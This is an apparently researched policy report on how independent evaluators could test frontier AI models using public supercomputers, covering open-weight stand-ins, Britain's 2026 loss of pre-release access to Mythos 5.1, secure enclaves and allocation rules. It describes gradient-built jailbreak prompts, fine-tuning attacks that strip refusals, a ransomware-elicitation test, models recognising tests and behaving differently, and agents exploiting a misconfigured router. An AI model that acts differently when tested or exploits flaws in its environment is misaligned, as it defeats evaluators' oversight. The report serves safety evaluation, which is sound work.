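Some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from researchers who used an open model's gradients to construct a prompt and then sent it to the closed models. Such prompts often look like gibberish, so a person writing attacks by hand would be very unlikely to find them.

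However, GPT-4 and Claude 2 date from 2023. Casper and colleagues do not give success rates, and developers can add filters that catch strange-looking text. When an attack fails to carry over, it is hard to tell whether the closed model resists attacks well or just differs from the stand-in. An evaluator can use a stand-in to choose which attacks to try, but should count only the ones that work on the closed model.

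Some findings about open models carry over to other open models better than others. The fine-tuning attacks in *TamperBench* worked at every model size the team tried, whereas Geodesic Research's method for confining bad behaviour to a special mode was unreliable at two of three sizes. An evaluator can therefore reasonably expect that fine-tuning would remove refusals from most closed models too, but has much less reason to assume that a subtler effect of training would appear in a particular closed model.

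Stand-ins are least useful for studying hidden behaviour. Our evaluator could find a pattern in Kimi K3's internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test. She would then know how to look for such a pattern, but not whether Claude has one, because that depends on how Anthropic trained it. She also cannot use Kimi K3 to judge Claude's safeguards, which may include filters and account monitoring outside the model's weights.

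Methods carry over to closed models more easily. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which developers would give evaluators full access to a mock version of a model, so that they could prepare tests on it and then submit them to run on the real one. An evaluator could do much of this preparation without the developer by using an open-weight model on a public machine. She would find crashes, scoring errors and badly worded questions before paying for tokens.

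A rehearsal like this may miss mistakes in the test environment. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than the Institute had intended. If the builders had rehearsed with a weaker open-weight agent, it might never have found that mistake.

Open models can also support rough forecasts, since they tend to reach the abilities of closed ones after a delay. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in May 2026. The Institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks, so the gap could differ in biology or persuasion.

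GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a gap of four to seven months suggests, as a rough guess, that open models will match it between January and April 2027. This assumes that the gap stays about the same and that developers keep releasing the weights of their best models. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, also expects open models with comparable cyber abilities in 2027. If the guess is right, evaluators with public compute will soon be able to study Astra-level hacking with full access to a model's internals.

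A delay of a few months matters a lot to someone who needs to know about a closed model now. One OpenAI model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and two later ones succeeded in every completed run. Kimi K3 got only about halfway through an earlier simulated attack. An evaluator who used Kimi K3 as a stand-in for a closed model that autumn would probably have concluded that AI agents could not yet break into a well-defended network.

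The published gap of four to seven months also compares models by release date. Developers have newer internal models, some of which METR tested for its Frontier Risk Report, so open models are further behind developers' newest models than the published gap suggests.

### Britain's test case in September and October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute lacked access to one of the most capable American models. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, calls the Institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly testing powerful models. The UK also had the Isambard-AI supercomputer, on which the government had promised the Institute dedicated capacity.

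Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a restricted group of partners. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model before launch but the Institute had not. The newspaper said this was the first time a major model had been kept from the Institute before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

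The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then confirmed part of this in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every American model.

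Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain it, because the Institute was still allowed to test the previous model, Mythos 5, despite a similar restriction, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

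On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment.

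The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said publicly that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models.

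| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Institute did not have Mythos 5.1 when it was released | Confirmed in the director's letter |
| It tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Confirmed in the same letter |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | Press reports from unnamed officials in both countries |
| The White House withdrew the request | Press report |
| The Institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, by 12 October | Confirmed in the minister's speech |
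| The Institute later received Mythos 5.1 | No public confirmation |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the figure probably reflects the timing of the news coverage more than the length of the loss. The Institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published. However, Narayan said that Britain had worked to "retain" access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, and ministers never confirmed that the Institute had lost access more widely.

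Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which belongs to Google. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. The Institute's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, are better evidence that OpenAI had. The Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. It said it expected to test other companies' models.

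It is also unclear how much testing the Institute lost. Its own safety pause would have ruled out its highest-risk cyber tests on any model for the first week of the 17 days. It could still have done other work, such as testing whether the models gave dangerous help with biology.

More public compute would not have shortened the gap. The Institute could have used Isambard-AI to fine-tune Kimi K3 throughout those weeks, but not to run Mythos 5.1. Narayan credited the breakthrough to diplomacy, including talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. An independent evaluator who loses access to a model has no comparable way to regain it.

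Evaluators also depend on the developer's government, because a company may be willing to share a model and still have to refuse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Under an order like that, a British citizen at an American university could keep her NAIRR allocation, since most of NAIRR's machines are open to foreigners, but lose access to the closed model she was using it to study.

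Observers disagreed about the significance of the withholding of Mythos 5.1 in September. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thought Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on the Institute for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2020 case for public compute, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and noted that the Institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. The episode may be less worrying because it involved one company and one model, and the Institute continued to test others.

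Even if the reversal was real, later reports of a White House request make the most reassuring version of events less likely. Narayan himself was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. According to The Indian Express, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so some critics want Parliament to make testing compulsory. Such a law would work best on companies that want to sell in Britain. It would have given the government little power over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other, according to the University of Surrey. A guarantee could address the lack of access more directly than another supercomputer. It would have helped in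 September only if it had covered unreleased models and prevented the US government from insisting on its own review first.

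## Could a closed model be tested on a public machine?

A developer could put an encrypted copy of a closed model on a public supercomputer and let an outside evaluator test it there, and neither would see the other's secrets. This would rely on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Evaluators now send their questions to the developer's servers. Both the questions and the model would instead go to a machine that someone else runs, such as a university.

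### How a test in an enclave would work

Our evaluator's ransomware test would take five steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave. It includes the code that runs the model, the code that asks the questions and marks the answers, and a rule about what may come out. Each of them calculates the software's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character.
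2. The developer encrypts the weights and copies them to the machine. The evaluator does the same with her questions. The university stores both files but has no key to either.
3. The university starts the enclave. The processor calculates the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the chip maker built in. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and compare the fingerprint with their own.
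4. If the fingerprints match, each of them sends a decryption key straight to the enclave. The model answers the questions in protected memory, which the university's administrators can't read.
5. The software releases only the agreed results, such as the share of requests in each category that got working help. The enclave then erases its keys, and the encrypted files are useless without them.

Without attestation, a developer in California could not tell a real enclave in Bristol from an ordinary program that imitates one and copies the weights. Even with attestation, both sides have to trust the company that made the chips. On Isambard-AI that is NVIDIA, which also develops open-weight models, so a rival developer might hesitate to trust it.

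The release rule would probably take the most negotiation. A developer has little reason to object to a table of percentages. But the evaluator may also want to study records of the model's internal activity, which came to 42 TB in the earlier example. Nobody could check that much data for leaked secrets, so her analysis would have to run inside the enclave too. If she had a new idea halfway through, she would need new software, a new fingerprint and a new agreement.

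### Why evaluators need secrecy too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that most proposals for deeper access protect only the developer. They call the wider difficulty a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. The problem exists when each pair of sets has something in common:

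P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the ransomware test, the model's internal activity belongs to both P_M and R_E. The test questions belong to both P_E and R_M, though less obviously. The developer doesn't need to read the questions, but it wants to be sure that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed rules, and it will see the questions if it watches her work.

A developer that has the questions could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. It could also prepare for the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

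Some developers offer a "zero data retention" option, a promise not to store what a customer sends. It is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that the developer keeps the promise. When ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on their reasoning benchmark, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and, as a precaution, kept their fully private set away from the company's API.

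An enclave would hide the questions from the developer's staff, but the model would still process them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, regardless of who owns the machine.

The evaluator also needs to know that she is testing the right model. A developer could load a version that refuses more often than the one it sells. An enclave can give her a fingerprint of the weights, but she would need to compare it with one from the servers that customers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could start by giving each version an arbitrary ID, which reveals nothing about how the model works. They hope for cryptographic proof in the longer term. Until then, the evaluator has to trust the developer to assign the IDs correctly.

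Keeping a test secret from the developer can also weaken it. After METR (then called ARC) tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. That seems right for the ransomware test, since a developer can explain its filters without seeing the questions.

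Another objection is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they aren't allowed to see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators. Our evaluator could also publish a fingerprint of her questions before the test and show that body the questions afterwards, so it could confirm she hadn't changed them.

### The evidence from trials is thin

Andrew Trask and colleagues described a proof of concept in 2024. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it ran only benchmarks, and the evaluators could see the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) but not its weights. So it revealed one of the developer's secrets, though not the most valuable one. Bucknall and colleagues don't report the model's size or how much the enclave slowed the model down.

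*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) described enclaves as the most promising way to keep a model's weights private during a remote test, but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. An enclave would have to include every chip that handles the unencrypted weights and the links between those chips. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, that means 16 GPUs to run the model and 168 to fine-tune it fully.

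A slowdown would matter less to an evaluator than to a company with customers waiting. If the enclave made the model ten times slower, the ransomware test would take nearly three days instead of seven hours and use about 11% of a full Gateway grant. A search of 360 fine-tuning attacks would go from 19,000 GPU-hours to 190,000, which would still fit in a large open-access award.

The alternatives to enclaves are further from use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without the key, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a model met some standard without revealing the model, but nobody has shown that they work for the largest models. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also let the developer see the whole audit, so they wouldn't protect the evaluator's questions.

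Bucknall and colleagues also propose a trusted intermediary, a neutral body that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. A public computing centre could fill this role with ordinary servers and no new technology, but the developer would have to trust the centre's staff with readable weights.

### What developers would worry about

The most serious worry is theft of the weights, which a developer can't recall once they are stolen. Using figures from 2024, Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. Governments also treat weights as a matter of national security.

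Besides enclaves, Tlaie and Farrell recommend ordinary precautions such as isolated networks, limits on what each person may do, and logs that nobody can secretly edit. They also suggest restricting how fast data can leave the machine, which suits this case well because the test results are much smaller than the model's weights. The 50,000 answers in the ransomware test take up about 200 MB as text and would leave in about 27 minutes over a link limited to one megabit per second. The trillion-parameter model's 1,000 GB of weights would take 93 days, and a thief would have to keep the link busy all that time without anyone noticing.

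Trade secrets are harder to protect because legitimate results can reveal some of them. Researchers have worked out one of a model's internal dimensions from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Evaluators want those probabilities so that they can measure the model's behaviour without asking each question many times. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could address this risk. An enclave could also use the probabilities internally and release only the averages.

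Engineering may be the most tedious obstacle. A developer tunes its software to its own servers and might have to adapt it for Isambard-AI's chips. Some of a recent model's ability also comes from how the developer generates its answers, for example by using more computing on each one. If the developer withheld that method to protect its secrets, the evaluator would underestimate the model. If the developer gave her some scores to reproduce, she could check her set-up as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

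Even a perfect copy of a model is only part of what customers use. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under a voluntary agreement, CAISI had early access and later attacked the released product. With only the weights in an enclave, it would probably have missed such flaws.

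### Is a university supercomputer secure enough?

Tlaie and Farrell rank attackers by what they call operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and give examples of what could go wrong in a remote test. The last column below assumes the enclave works as designed.

| Level | Attacker | Example | Would an enclave protect the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | Someone finds an access key that a user posted by accident | Yes, though the finder might be able to query the model |
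| OC2 | Professional opportunists | A badly configured shared system shows one project's data to another | Yes |
| OC3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An intruder uses login details that an evaluator stored carelessly | Yes, though the intruder might be able to query the model |
| OC4 | Institutions with leading hacking abilities | Attackers exploit a known flaw that the operator hasn't fixed | Only if the flaw lies outside the enclave |
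| OC5 | States running well-funded campaigns | Attackers infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use | Not reliably |

An enclave would help most with the risks of sharing a machine. Isambard-AI's users include other developers, and a foreign company would not want them to be able to read its weights. An enclave would help least against foreign states, the attackers that worry governments most. Those attackers also threaten developers' own data centres, but keeping a second copy of the weights at a university would give them another place to steal from. The university would need to be about as secure as the developer to avoid being the easier target.

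The evaluator can limit the danger by keeping the weights on the public machine only briefly. The ransomware test would need them for only a few hours, though a study of the model's internals might need them for months.

A university that wanted to meet the developers' requirements would also struggle to find an agreed standard. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, published a report that matches types of access to their risks and lists security controls. Google supported the project and would benefit from strict rules on who can handle its models, but an agreed standard does seem to be missing. Louise Marie Hurel, a co-author of the report, said that the risks of giving outsiders access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

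The operator also has to protect other people from the model. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident involving agents that had internet access. It had given them access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The Institute resumed most evaluations after doing security work that it described as a first phase.

One of its new precautions, monitoring tests as they run, conflicts with the purpose of an enclave, because university administrators who can't see inside the enclave can't see an agent misbehaving there. They could cut the enclave off from the internet, but then the evaluator couldn't run tests that need internet access. A better answer might be to put monitoring software inside the enclave that could stop a run and report the reason to the operator. The developer and the evaluator would both have to agree to this beforehand.

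Monitoring is worth the effort because, according to Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the Zero Energy results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

### Testing on the developer's premises

The weights don't have to leave the developer if the evaluator visits the developer's site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this for security, because the developer keeps full control over who can reach the model and the risk of theft falls. Voluntary visits are already possible, but they think compulsory ones are unfeasible for now. No international body inspects AI companies as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying.

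An evaluator who visits the company can also see evidence that isn't in the model's weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should interview staff and read a company's internal records as well as examine its models. The company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors.

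The paper grades audits by how much an outsider can rely on them.

| AI Assurance Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An audit of a particular system over a limited period, relying heavily on what the company says | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
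| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An enclave could help an auditor move up this scale, because she would have a signed record of what ran instead of the developer's account of it. The enclave alone wouldn't be enough for AAL-2, which also requires information about the company itself.

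Bucknall and colleagues identify a weakness in several earlier proposals. If the model is tested on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch the test. But an enclave can run on those servers as well as on a university's. The evaluator would check the attestation from her own office, send encrypted questions and receive the agreed results. The developer's administrators couldn't read the questions, and the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

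The risk of physical attack greatly weakens the case for moving closed models to public machines. An attacker who can physically handle a chip has the best chance of extracting its secrets, so each side would rather have the hardware in its own building. A developer that hosts the test and cheats might learn some questions, which the evaluator can replace, but if the university hosts it and someone breaks in, the developer might permanently lose control of the weights.

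A public machine would still have some advantages. The developer couldn't slow the test by giving the evaluator too few GPUs, and a public grant would pay for the computing. Once the enclave had its keys, the developer also couldn't switch the model off halfway through, unless the agreed software let it. These benefits would matter most in a long programme of fine-tuning attacks, which needs many GPUs for weeks, and very little in a test that takes seven hours.

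### What the law could add

An evaluator who can't persuade a developer to cooperate needs someone who can compel it to. The European Commission has some of that power under Article 92 of the AI Act, and an enclave arguably counts as one of the technical means of access it can demand. But it's unclear from that wording whether the Commission could make a company copy its weights, even encrypted, to a public machine such as JUPITER. A developer would probably argue that an API was enough, or that the test could run in an enclave on its own servers.

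The Commission might have more success with that second arrangement. It could ask a developer to let the Commission's experts fine-tune a model or study its internals without moving the weights. Either way, the article would help only the AI Office and the independent experts the Commission appoints. A university group with an allocation on a European supercomputer could not invoke it for its own project.

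Tlaie and Farrell note that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all the data relevant to the audit. They wanted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to endorse tests that go beyond inputs and outputs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluators now have little bargaining power because a developer can refuse access. They warn that a badly drafted law could overcorrect by forcing the developer to grant access without adequate security, which could put the model at risk.

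Britain has Isambard-AI but no comparable legal power. In October 2026 the government promised new protections against AI threats and said it would legislate where necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

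Britain is not home to any major AI developer, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out, so the weights of almost any leading closed model would have to cross a border to reach the British machine in Bristol. American restrictions could prevent that. Anthropic switched off two models under the order of June 2026. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that the company restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after nationality checks were introduced, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

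A government that restricts foreigners' use of a model would probably object even more to a foreign university holding the weights. It might still object if the weights were encrypted, because they would be outside the country and American officials could not inspect or protect the machine.

An American developer could keep its model in the country by using a machine in the National AI Research Resource, such as Vista in Texas. Foreign evaluators might still need permission to run tests there. The US government's interest in who tests a model, and in what sequence, also extends beyond any single order. When it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain, an unnamed official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro.

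### Which obstacles can engineers remove?

Engineers could test enclaves without using a closed model. A public computing centre could put Kimi K3 in one and measure how much it slowed down, whether it gave the same answers as a copy running outside the enclave, and whether a team of hired attackers could extract the weights. Nobody would lose anything if the attackers succeeded, because the weights are already public. The centre could start with a 70-billion-parameter model, which fits on two GPUs in a single server, and work up to one that fills several servers.

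If the experiment went well, a developer could no longer say that the method was untested at that size. It could still refuse to supply the key, or its government could forbid it from doing so. An evaluator would need the developer's agreement or a legal right to the test, and might also need an export licence if the machine were abroad. A developer that wanted to cooperate but feared theft could begin with an older closed model that it no longer sold, since losing those weights would harm it much less.

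## How would public compute have to be allocated to serve evaluators?

Governments designed programmes like AIRR and NAIRR for scientific projects, which last months and can usually wait for a review. But an evaluator's results are most useful in the first few weeks after an open-weight model is released, while cloud companies decide whether to host it and security teams work out what criminals could do with it.

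Britain's Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours and is quick by the standards of public computing. As of October 2026, UKRI's guidance for applicants, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, estimates that successful applicants will get access one month after applying. Suppose a developer releases a trillion-parameter model today, and our evaluator needs three days to write her application and three more to set up her test.

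1. **Day 0.** The developer publishes the weights.
2. **Day 3.** She submits an online form and two documents. One member of a joint team from UKRI and the ministry reviews them. The team awards time once a fortnight.
3. **Day 33.** She gets access, copies the weights onto the machine and reproduces a few of the developer's published scores to check her set-up.
4. **Day 36.** She runs the ransomware test, which takes seven hours once the job starts.
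5. **Day 124.** Her three months on the machine end.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on day 22, before our evaluator could have logged in. The route has become faster, though. UKRI (2025) allowed up to two months for granting access, which would have delayed her test until the tenth week.

When there isn't enough computing time for every good proposal, UKRI chooses partly by lottery, and it doesn't reconsider unsuccessful applications. It also gives priority to people who have never used the resource before, which is fair to newcomers but disadvantages an organisation that needs the machine repeatedly to test every major release.

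Our evaluator could avoid the delay by holding a grant before the model comes out. She could propose to test whichever open-weight models appear during her three months, though she would have to word this carefully because the machine's terms limit her to the project she described. UKRI sets no limit on how many times a researcher may apply, as long as each project stands alone, so four consecutive grants would cover a whole year.

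Large grants are harder to time around a model's release. The *AI open access call* (2026) closed on 17 July, ten days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. The first projects could start on 24 August, four weeks after the release. A group could have begun work on Kimi K3 then if it had already applied with a general plan, but the release came too late to prompt a new application.

The delay does little harm to cheap tests because an evaluator in a hurry can rent GPUs, which would cost about $330 for the ransomware test. A month's wait also matters less for a thorough search for the best attack, which takes weeks anyway. The rules cause the most trouble for evaluators who need hundreds of GPUs within days of a model's release.

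### A day's priority costs less than a permanent reserve

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard-AI, expects users to spread their allocation evenly over a project. Its *Resource Management Model* calls using a year's allocation in one month unfair to others. A Gateway grant spread over three months comes to about 770 GPU-hours a week. Full fine-tuning of the trillion-parameter model occupies 168 GPUs and would use up a week's share in under five hours.

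The limits on job size are more generous. According to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Job scheduling*, no job may run for more than 24 hours, so longer jobs have to save their progress and restart. The machine's small first phase appears to cap each project at 32 GPUs. The published limits for the much larger second phase cover the number of jobs, not GPUs, so an evaluator could request 168 GPUs at once but would have to wait until that many were free.

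The centre also sets aside a few nodes for people who can't wait in the queue. A user can have up to 16 GPUs for eight hours, at a 50% premium. Sixteen GPUs are just enough to run the trillion-parameter model, but Kimi K3 needs 24. The centre bars large volumes of routine work from these nodes, so our evaluator could use them to check her set-up but should send her 50,000 requests through the ordinary queue.

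A standing reserve for evaluators would solve the problem of waiting, and there are precedents for setting time aside. The government has promised the AI Security Institute dedicated capacity, and Williams (2025) reports in *The Isambards* that the University of Bristol has a 5% share of Isambard-AI. An early ministry proposal for the AI Research Resource, shown in slides from the *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), includes vetted teams and "reservation-based options". None of these arrangements is for outside evaluators, so what follows extends them and is not a published proposal.

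A reserve could tie up a lot of compute or very little, depending on its form. Keeping 468 GPUs permanently free for full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would take up nearly 9% of the machine, and those GPUs would be idle most of the time. Evaluators would do better with a right to go to the front of the queue a few days a year.

Suppose evaluators could claim 468 GPUs for 24 hours, twelve times a year. Each day would use about 11,200 GPU-hours, enough in principle for 65 attacks of 100 million tokens each. Because no job lasts longer than a day, the operator could free the GPUs within 24 hours without cancelling anyone's work. Nodes that became free early would sit idle until the others were ready, for perhaps half a day on average. Including that idle time, the twelve days would take about 0.4% of the machine's annual capacity.

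UKRI and the ministry could use their existing power to pause other projects for an independent evaluator, but someone would have to decide which model releases justified a pause. A fixed rule, such as a threshold score on a public benchmark, would be harder to influence than an official's judgement, but developers could aim to score just below the threshold.

### Who should get in?

Priority is of little use if the evaluator still has to wait a month for approval. Officials could approve her organisation, staff and methods once, and let her start within a day or two of any release. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, recommend accrediting the third parties that develop evaluations. They don't discuss supercomputer time, but the same accreditation could also qualify evaluators for it.

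Accreditation could give all the fast access to a few established groups and exclude a doctoral student with a better attack. Whoever grants accreditation could also quietly drop a troublesome critic. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, as would keeping the Gateway lottery open to researchers without accreditation.

Non-profits and companies need to be eligible too, since many evaluators work outside universities. UKRI's 2025 guidance opened Gateway to charities, non-profits and businesses of any size. Some American machines are more restrictive. Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* limits project leaders on the New York consortium's machines to staff of its member institutions, so METR would need a partner at one of them to lead its project.

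Even in Britain, eligible non-academic organisations must cover part of a project's costs themselves. To comply with subsidy law, UKRI limits the share that free computing can cover. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the limit is 70%. If a full Gateway grant is worth $30,000, at the hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, the organisation must spend about $13,000 of its own on the project. For the largest open-access award, it would have to spend $1.8 million. Salaries can presumably count towards this, but many small non-profits don't have $1.8 million to spend in total.

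Evaluation companies face two more obstacles. UKRI describes the route for small and medium-sized businesses as support for AI products before they go to market, which fits a firm developing a testing tool better than one testing somebody else's model. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms* also forbid any commercial use and require users to make their results freely available, so a company couldn't use its allocation on a private job for a paying client.

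That second restriction seems worth keeping, because without it a developer could hire a contractor to test its model on public machines and then suppress the report. It is unclear how the restriction applies to the start-ups that use Isambard-AI through the Sovereign AI fund, and they may have separate agreements.

Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. The grant terms in Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1* require the university to have a policy for managing conflicts and let the funder ask how it handles them. Gateway applicants are fairly well protected because an official reads their proposals. In the open-access call, other applicants review the proposals, and some of them may work for developers. Rules for evaluators' proposals could go further and bar anyone who works for the developer under test, or owns its shares, from reviewing them. In a small field, this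 would also exclude some of the people best able to judge the proposal.

### May users remove a model's safeguards?

AI safety has a stronger claim on Isambard-AI than the recent calls for proposals suggest. Schedule 1 lists "AI safety research" first among the machine's purposes. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's Schedule 4, the public grant supports research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". An evaluator whose proposal doesn't fit the government's current priorities could cite these documents, although they don't oblige UKRI to choose the project.

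Neither the access terms nor the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* mentions jailbreaking, fine-tuning attacks or the removal of safeguards. Several general rules could still apply to evaluators. The terms prohibit using the machine for "illegal or immoral purposes" and give "sending spam or malicious software" as an example of misuse. The policy bars work outside the approved project and anything that brings the university into disrepute.

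The ransomware test would leave working malicious code, written by the model, on the machine. Our evaluator wouldn't send it to anyone, so on a plain reading she would not break the rule. But her compliance would depend on one verb in the rule, and an administrator who found the files might not read it so closely. She should describe the test in her application and get the centre's agreement in writing.

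The policy already has a procedure for other sensitive material. Researchers who need to store extremist content must get written permission from an ethics committee, and then notify the university's information security team and the director of the centre, among others. The centre could adopt a similar procedure for tests of dangerous capabilities. This would take evaluators some time, so an approved group should be able to get permission once for a type of test and then run that test on each new model.

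The *Access Terms* place most of the liability on the evaluator's institution. It is responsible for everything its users do on the machine and for complying with export controls on the project's output, which would include altered weights. It must also cover the university's costs if a third party makes a claim over the institution's use of the machine. The university limits most of its liability to £1,000.

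Suppose someone stole a version of Kimi K3 that our evaluator had trained to write ransomware, and used it to attack a hospital. A large university could probably defend itself against a legal claim, but a non-profit with ten staff might not survive one. If the government wants small groups to do this work, it may have to share the liability for approved tests, although evaluators would then have less reason to be careful.

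How closely the operator supervises evaluators should depend mainly on how much danger their experiments add to what the public can already do. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and removing its refusals is cheap, so another copy without refusals adds little danger. The operator could reasonably ask the evaluator to encrypt that copy and delete it afterward. A model trained to be as capable as possible in biology adds more danger, because making one takes more skill and data than most people have. Its weights shouldn't leave the machine, and few people should have access to them.

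Agents with internet access need live monitoring, as the AI Security Institute's own incident showed. Evaluators shouldn't assume that the university provides it. For sensitive government work, the *Access Terms* require users to apply the necessary controls themselves because "the Facility will not apply them automatically". The university can halt any program that threatens the machine or its other users, but only if it notices the threat.

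The terms also favour publication. Users must share their useful results with the public, and the university claims no rights over what they produce. Users don't have to submit papers for approval first, though UKRI's award letters add further conditions. Our evaluator would have to publish her success rates, but she could argue that a prompt that produces ransomware isn't a useful result. The main threat to her freedom to publish is the university's right to sue over damage to its reputation if she breaks the terms, which might make a cautious research office wary of a paper with "ransomware" in the title.

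### Whom does the evaluator depend on instead?

Our evaluator now needs the government's goodwill instead of the developer's. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has replaced DSIT in the guidance, make the final decisions on Gateway grants. UKRI shares every application with BIST.

Their priorities can change quickly. In November 2025, UKRI asked whether a project was within the programme's scope, whether the machine would add value and whether there were compliance concerns. Less than a year later, it also asked how the project would support the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policies. An evaluator can probably connect the ransomware test to defence or "safer streets", both of which are on the list, but it would be harder to make that case for a study of whether models flatter their users.

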